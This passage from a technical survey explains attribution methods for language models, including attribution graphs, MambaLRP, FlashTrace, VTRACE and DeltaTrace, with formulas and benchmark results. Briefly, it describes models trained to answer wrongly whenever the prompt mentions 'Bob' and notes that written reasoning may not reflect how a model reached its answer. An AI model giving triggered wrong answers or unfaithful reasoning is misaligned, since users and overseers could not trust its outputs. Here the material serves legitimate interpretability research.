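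Ferrando and Voita applied the method to 1,000 sentences in Llama 2 7B. They found heads that generally attend to the previous token and others that join the fragments of a split word. Heads were more active in the lower layers. The last feed-forward block was very important, which fits the late rise in layer contributions that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. But Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with known circuits only in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, so the evidence that the routes are correct does not extend to Llama 2, which has 32.

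### Learning a ranking of components

Estimating every component's effect separately ignores how components work together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a ranking by gradient descent while the model itself stays fixed. Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and turns the components' current scores $s_i$ into a mask whose values add up to $k$:

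$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method chooses the constant $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to the budget. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask is about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of one, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of two. Each component keeps a share $\alpha_i$ of its own activation and takes the rest from the second prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because the budget varies, the same scores have to work for small and large circuits, with each smaller circuit contained in the larger ones.

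Arora and colleagues prove that when their method starts from equal scores, a single step of ordinary gradient descent produces, on average, the scores of integrated gradients, with a weighting along the path that depends on how often each budget occurs. With further training, the ranking can move away from those scores. They also argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, because it learns an order and optimizes for a task the researcher has chosen.

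They evaluated the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces all others with their activations on the second prompt. If $d$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$\frac{d_{\text{circuit}} - d_{\text{all replaced}}}{d_{\text{full model}} - d_{\text{all replaced}}}$$

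and the benchmark's score is the area under this value for circuits of increasing size. Arora and colleagues report a score of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own tests on the public set, the method also beat every baseline they tuned, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, by a statistically significant margin.

A higher score on this benchmark doesn't always mean a more faithful circuit. Circuits that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer is, on average, more than five times the full model's, presumably because the circuits leave out components that reduce it. The training also maximizes the logit difference that the benchmark measures, so the method resembles EQO, the image method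 that did well on an insertion test by optimizing for it.

Arora and colleagues note that the score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, so they added a measure called compactness. It measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, with more weight given to small circuits. On compactness, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and did slightly worse for others. It could beat integrated gradients if they drew small budgets more often, but this lowered the benchmark score. The method's advantage over a good gradient method is therefore much smaller when circuits are judged by whether they still give the right answer.

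In their comparison of rankings, the methods largely agreed on attention heads. On feed-forward blocks, the gradient methods with low scores disagreed with Matryoshka attribution, while activation patching, AttnLRP and the other learned masks produced rankings similar to it. Together with the results of RelP, this suggests that simple gradient estimates are particularly weak on whole feed-forward blocks. Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking from many prompts, so it can identify the components that generally matter for a task but cannot explain why one prompt received the answer it did.

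### Cross-layer transcoders

Neurons are awkward units of explanation because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace a model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to continue with a certain letter.

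A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream, $a^\ell$ for the features and $\hat y^\ell$ for the reconstructed output at layer $\ell$,

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

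JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the real and reconstructed outputs, plus a penalty on active features.

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the chains of features in an explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. But if the model really strengthens its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the merged version leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give this as an example of how their method can be unfaithful.

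The transcoder also grows quickly with depth, because each layer's features need a separate matrix for every layer they write to. The small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied needs 153 such matrices for its 17 feed-forward blocks, and a model with 94 blocks would need 4,465. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor.

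### The replacement model and its errors

Ameisen and colleagues substituted the reconstructed outputs for the feed-forward blocks and called the result the *replacement model*. With 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The average reconstruction error was 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, it was 21.7 per cent even with 30 million features.

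A replacement that changes half of these predictions can't explain them reliably, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back what the reconstruction missed as a constant, called an *error node*. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators at their original values. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference for any set of features.

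With everything else frozen, the effects between features are linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all direct paths through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The contributions that arrive at a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so completeness holds for every step. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the logits.

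A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every contribution, rescale the contributions to each node to sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Removing the nodes with the least influence makes a typical graph about ten times smaller, while the share of the behaviour it explains falls by 20 per cent. Like attention rollout, the calculation ignores signs, so contributions of +5 and −5 to the same feature would each count as influential even though they cancel out.

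The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not include.

### What the graphs leave out

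Frozen attention is a more serious problem in other prompts. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but did not show why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. ALTI-Logit and DePass also leave the attention pattern unexplained, but this gap may be easier to overlook in a graph with labeled steps.

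Error nodes can hide even more. They feed into features but have no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also show only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer a question. If Haiku invents an answer, that may be because a feature was inactive, and researchers have to guess which of millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

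### Checking the graphs by intervention

Because the local replacement model might work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues tested its graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiment supports the separation between last digit and approximate size better than it supports any detailed account of how the model computes either.

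In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence estimated in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Part of this agreement is guaranteed because the experiments also froze attention, which leaves the direct connection between two features almost fixed by the weights. The experiments therefore mainly test the graph's accuracy on effects that pass through other features. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change an output, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

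Ameisen and colleagues measured how error grows with depth by making the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing the resulting changes in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. As the differences compounded over more layers, the direction of the changes gradually became less accurate, and their size could become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later but much worse many layers later, even in a model with 18 layers.

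Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause much of the error in size. If an intervention doubles the vector (3, 4), normalization in the original model still returns 0.85 as the first output, but with a frozen denominator the output rises to 1.70. The same approximation works well in RelP when a patch barely changes a vector's length. It is less suitable for strong interventions whose effects pass through many layers.

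Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open-weight models, which lets outside researchers repeat such checks. Arora and colleagues later used a sparse autoencoder, a related kind of network, to obtain features from feed-forward outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. Their learned ranking again scored higher on the benchmark than gradient methods did. The experiment did not test attribution graphs, and the benchmark rewards exaggerated effects, but the result suggests that even with a fixed set of features, linear estimates may not identify the ones that best preserve an answer.

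## State-space models and long generated reasoning

The methods described so far explain a prediction made in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Two developments have made this path longer. Recurrent language models have returned and are now deep, so information can travel through dozens of layers and thousands of time steps. Many models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each generated token passes through every layer and then becomes input for the next token. If a 36-layer model writes 5,000 tokens before answering, a route from the prompt to the answer can pass through up to 180,000 layer computations.

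### Relevance propagation in Mamba

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is the best-known of the new recurrent designs. Its central part is a *selective state-space layer*, which carries a state $h_t$ from one token to the next:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ control how much of the old state remains, how much of the new input enters and what the output takes from the state. They act much like the gates of an LSTM, and the layer also computes them from the input. But the state doesn't pass through a tanh, so the update is linear once the matrices are known. Mamba then multiplies the output by another gate. The original Mamba models have 24 layers at 130 million parameters and 64 at 2.8 billion.

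Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started with gradient times input and looked for steps at which the total relevance changed. They found three:

- The activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18.
- The state-space matrices depend on the input, so their derivatives add a further term to the total.
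- Both factors of the final gated product depend on the input, which doubles the relevance.

MambaLRP corrects the problem in the activation function by treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, and the one in the state-space layer by treating the three matrices as constants. It uses AttnLRP's equal split for the final multiplication. Computing the scores takes only one forward and one backward pass.

Holding the matrices fixed amounts to applying the old LSTM rule for gates. It makes the recurrence exactly linear, so a longer text adds no approximation error, but like the old rule, it gives a word no credit for making the model clear its state. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the LSTM rule with the equal split at the final gate. The LSTM rule did worse, with a faithfulness score of 1.58 on film reviews against 1.98 for the equal split.

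These scores come from the same kind of test as AttnLRP's. The table covers film reviews, as well as short biographies, which a model sorts by medical occupation. The scores depend on the size of each model's logits, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Reviews, 130M | Reviews, 2.8B | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
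| Gradient times input | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.20 | −1.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | −0.68 | 1.66 | −1.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Attention rollout, adapted to Mamba | 0.66 | 0.45 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.16 | 3.91 | 7.08 |

MambaLRP did best on all four text datasets at every model size. The rule for the state-space matrices mattered most. Removing it lowered the score on reviews from 1.98 to 0.58, while removing the rule for the activation function lowered the score only to 1.94.

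SmoothGrad's results are more relevant to the question of depth. It beat random scores on all four datasets with the smallest model but did worse than random on all four with both larger models. This looks like the failure we would expect from the work on shattered gradients. But the larger models are also wider, and the experiments used the same noise level for all the models, which may not have suited the larger ones.

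On documents of up to 8,192 tokens, MambaLRP gave most relevance to the last few tokens but also found relevant tokens throughout the text. In one case, the model completed a sentence with the year of an album's release, and the relevant tokens included earlier dates. Relevance can therefore propagate back through thousands of state updates without vanishing, although this example doesn't show that the relevance scores are accurate.

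### Other tools for recurrent models

MambaLRP needed new rules because Mamba has new operations, but tools that only read or change the residual stream needed far less adaptation. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design.

One was *steering*, which adds a vector to the stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. It worked in Mamba, but for many behaviours the effect was somewhat weaker than in a Transformer trained on the same data. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the Transformer. Steering had little effect on sycophancy in either model. Changing Mamba's recurrent state as well as the stream slightly increased the effect of steering.

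The *tuned lens*, which learns a linear map from the stream to a prediction at every layer, worked about as well as it does in Transformers. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. The last tool was a set of linear classifiers used to detect the correct answer in the stream. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". Classifiers trained only on easy prompts that mentioned "Alice" could still identify the right answers to hard questions that mentioned "Bob", scoring above 0.7, where chance is 0.5.

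None of these tools scores input words, so their success is not evidence about whether attribution methods transfer. The tools transferred because Mamba and RWKV, like Transformers, add each layer's output to a residual stream. An attribution method must also account for the computation inside each layer, where the architectures differ.

### Layers used in a loop

Some models run the same block of layers several times before they predict. The ten-layer tent map was a loop of this kind, since each layer applied the same function. An attribution method can treat the loop as an ordinary deep network whose weights repeat. A block of 4 layers that runs 16 times becomes a network of 64 layers, and the existing rules for attention and normalization apply to each layer. The errors can also compound over all 64 layers, even though the model has weights for only 4.

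Looping makes internal components harder to score, because the same attention head acts in every pass. If a head adds 2 to a logit in one pass and subtracts 2 in the next, its total contribution is zero even though it was active in both. When the model itself determines when to stop, a word might affect the answer mainly by causing an extra pass. A method that holds the number of passes fixed would miss this effect, much as freezing attention hides a word's effect on where a head attends.

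### An answer that depends on intermediate text

Suppose a prompt states that a box holds 4 pens and a crate holds 3 boxes, and asks how many pens are left in 2 crates after 5 go missing. The model writes "4 × 3 = 12, 12 × 2 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19" and answers "19". It can produce this answer by copying the last number in its reasoning. An attribution for the answer might give 0.9 to that number, 0.1 to the words "how many", and nothing to the four numbers in the question.

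This is a fair description of the last step. If somebody changed the 4 in the prompt to a 6 but left the reasoning unchanged, the model would probably still answer 19, but it would answer 31 if it could rewrite the reasoning. Users who want to know which parts of the question determined the answer are usually interested in the second case. But derivatives don't pass through the choice of a token, because that choice is discrete.

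One way to avoid this is to attribute the reasoning tokens to earlier tokens as well, and pass their credit back. Suppose that 0.6 of the credit for the 19 in the reasoning goes to "24" and 0.4 to the 5 in the prompt, that the credit for "24" is split equally between "12" and the 2, and that the credit for "12" is split equally between the 4 and the 3. The table shows the credit that reaches the prompt.

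| Words in the prompt | Answer only | One round of passing back | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "how many" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 each |

After three rounds all the credit has reached the prompt. The numbers used early in the reasoning take the most rounds to reach.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with AttnLRP on Qwen3 8B, using a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80 per cent to over 90 per cent. The proportion of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10 per cent of the input by credit fell from 26 per cent without reasoning to below 10 per cent with it.

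### FlashTrace

Passing credit back in this way is slow with most methods, because they explain one output token at a time and a chain of reasoning can contain thousands. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, explains a whole span of tokens at once. It uses ALTI's measure of how much shorter a vector would become without a given contribution, but applies it to the sum of the vectors in the span $S$. If $v_j$ is what a head takes from token $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight with which token $i$ attends to it, the contribution to the span is

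$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The vector $v_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, so the method computes it only once, however long the span is.

FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then explains the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it has just received, and can repeat this for further rounds. If $w^{(k)}$ contains the prompt's scores in round $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in that round, the final scores are

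$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

In the pen example, $\rho_0$ is 0.9 and the score for the 5 in the next round is 0.4. Multiplying them gives the 0.36 in the table. Pan and colleagues used only one round of passing credit back in their experiments and found it sufficient. In the example, one round would leave 54 per cent of the credit in the reasoning. Real models can attend directly to early parts of the reasoning, so one round may reach further than it does here, but a strictly sequential calculation would need more rounds.

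FlashTrace's speed depends on two simplifications. First, it sums the vectors in a span, which can hide a contribution. Suppose two target vectors are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and a source token adds (2, 0) to each. The source would receive credit for the first target alone. But the targets sum to (0, 2), and removing the source's total of (4, 0) would make that vector longer, so the source receives no credit. Second, FlashTrace adds up its scores over layers by position. A vector in a late layer may contain information from many words, yet its credit goes to the word at that position. This avoids the convergence that affects rollout but ignores the mixing within the prompt.

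For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while information flow routes took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. That version took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, but it was more faithful, scoring 0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better.

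This score, called RISE, measures how quickly the probability of the original response falls as the highest-ranked prompt tokens are masked step by step. The response stays fixed and includes the reasoning. Masking the 4 in the pen example would therefore count because it makes "12" less probable, even if the final answer is as probable as before. The test shows which prompt words support the text the model wrote. If a model's written reasoning had little to do with how it reached its answer, a method could do well on the test and still explain the answer wrongly.

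Compared with information flow routes, the method reduced RISE by more than half on HotpotQA, another question-answering set, and by 12 per cent on MoreHopQA, but by less than 2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. AttnLRP did worse than both methods on all three. On Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement on MATH was larger, with RISE falling from 0.435 for information flow routes to 0.391 for the method.

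### Adding up every path

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, object that a few rounds follow only some of the routes through the reasoning. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all of them. It first builds a matrix $\hat W$ whose entry for two tokens measures how closely the vector that attention takes from the earlier one matches the update at the later one, averaged over layers. The total over paths of every length is then

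$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \gamma^3 \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

Ameisen and colleagues used this series to prune attribution graphs. Here the number of terms is finite, because a token can only influence later ones. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to long paths.

The choice of $\gamma$ matters more as the text grows. For a token 3,000 positions before the answer, the total contribution over all paths would be about 20 times the direct contribution if every entry of $\gamma \hat W$ were 0.001, and about 9 trillion times if every entry were 0.01. VTRACE also multiplies a token's outgoing total by one plus its incoming total, so a token can rank higher because earlier tokens contribute a lot to it. Its scores are therefore useful for ranking tokens but can't be read as shares of the output.

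All of VTRACE's results come from vision-language models, which receive both an image and text. In one example, the evidence was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it second. VTRACE then rescales the image and text scores to match how much the response's probability falls when each kind of input is masked.

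The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two of the six benchmarks, with image and text tokens ranked together. Insertion restores the highest-ranked tokens first, so a higher score is better. Deletion is the RISE test described above.

| Method | MathVista, insertion | MathVista, deletion | MMMU, insertion | MMMU, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.331 | 0.604 | 0.241 |
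| Information flow routes | 0.516 | 0.269 | 0.608 | 0.195 |
| AttnLRP | 0.512 | 0.274 | 0.615 | 0.191 |
| FlashTrace | 0.574 | 0.241 | 0.629 | 0.178 |
| VTRACE | 0.647 | 0.178 | 0.660 | 0.159 |

Across all six benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.1 per cent on insertion and 18.0 per cent on deletion. Most of the improvement depends on following the paths. Average insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without that step, but only to 0.602 without the rescaling. The method takes little computation because the same matrix can be used to explain any part of the response. Explaining one span took 0.24 seconds, and explaining every generated token took 0.26. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 gigabytes of memory and AttnLRP needed 87.

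### Comparing two runs

The more recent *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids passing credit back in rounds by taking the log-probability of the entire response as the output to explain. In the pen example, the 4 then gets credit directly for making "12" more probable. But words also get credit for parts of the reasoning that the answer never used. That credit could be a large part of the total, since *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that only a small fraction of a long chain of reasoning contributes meaningfully to the answer.

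DeltaTrace runs the model on the original prompt and again with the context tokens replaced by an end-of-text token. At every operation it then uses the slope between the two runs in place of the derivative:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0} \quad \text{instead of} \quad f'(a_1)$$

where $a$ is the input and $h$ the output of an operation $f$. For the ten-layer tent map, with 0 as the second input, this gives the correct score of 0.8, where gradient times input gave −307. It also helps with saturated attention. If a position's score rises from 0 to 8 while its only competitor stays at 0, the derivative at the end is 0.0003, but the slope between the two runs is 0.062. DeltaTrace doesn't freeze the attention weights, so a word can receive credit for directing attention. The scores add up to the difference between the two runs.

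Liang and colleagues tested it on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. The table gives RISE for Qwen3 8B on four of the thirteen tasks. Variable tracking requires following a chain of assignments, where one variable may take its value from another.

| Task | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving eight facts | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
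| Variable tracking, four steps | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) score on ten of the thirteen tasks, and its advantage was largest on tasks that required reasoning. The test favors DeltaTrace because both replace words with the same end-of-text token. On a sample of 16 examples, DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace (11.4 seconds in total versus 12.2).

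The repeat also changes the assessment of the older methods. The relevant assignments in variable tracking are known, so one can count how many of their tokens a method ranks in its top 10 per cent.

| Variable tracking | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, Pan and colleagues | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Two steps, Liang and colleagues | 81% | 83% | 72% |
| Four steps, Pan and colleagues | 25% | 23% | 76% |
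| Four steps, Liang and colleagues | 70% | 71% | 68% |

When Liang and colleagues repeated the test, they ranked only the passage's tokens, leaving out the question and instructions. FlashTrace's large lead disappeared, even though it had three rounds of passing credit back. The older methods had probably found the right assignments in the original test too, but ranked parts of the question above them. On HotpotQA, the older methods also beat FlashTrace at finding every supporting sentence, and AttnLRP did slightly better than DeltaTrace. The reasoning may absorb most of the credit and still leave enough on the prompt to rank its words correctly, so how much of the problem remains depends on whether one needs the size of the scores or only their order.

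DeltaTrace also works on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores associations in a memory and uses gates to keep or overwrite them. DeltaTrace lets credit flow into these gates, whereas MambaLRP does not let it flow into the state-space matrices. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE score than FlashTrace on nine of the thirteen tasks, and it found every supporting sentence in 96 per cent of HotpotQA examples, compared with 58 per cent for FlashTrace. The comparison included no other methods, so it remains unclear how much of the gain comes from giving the gates credit.
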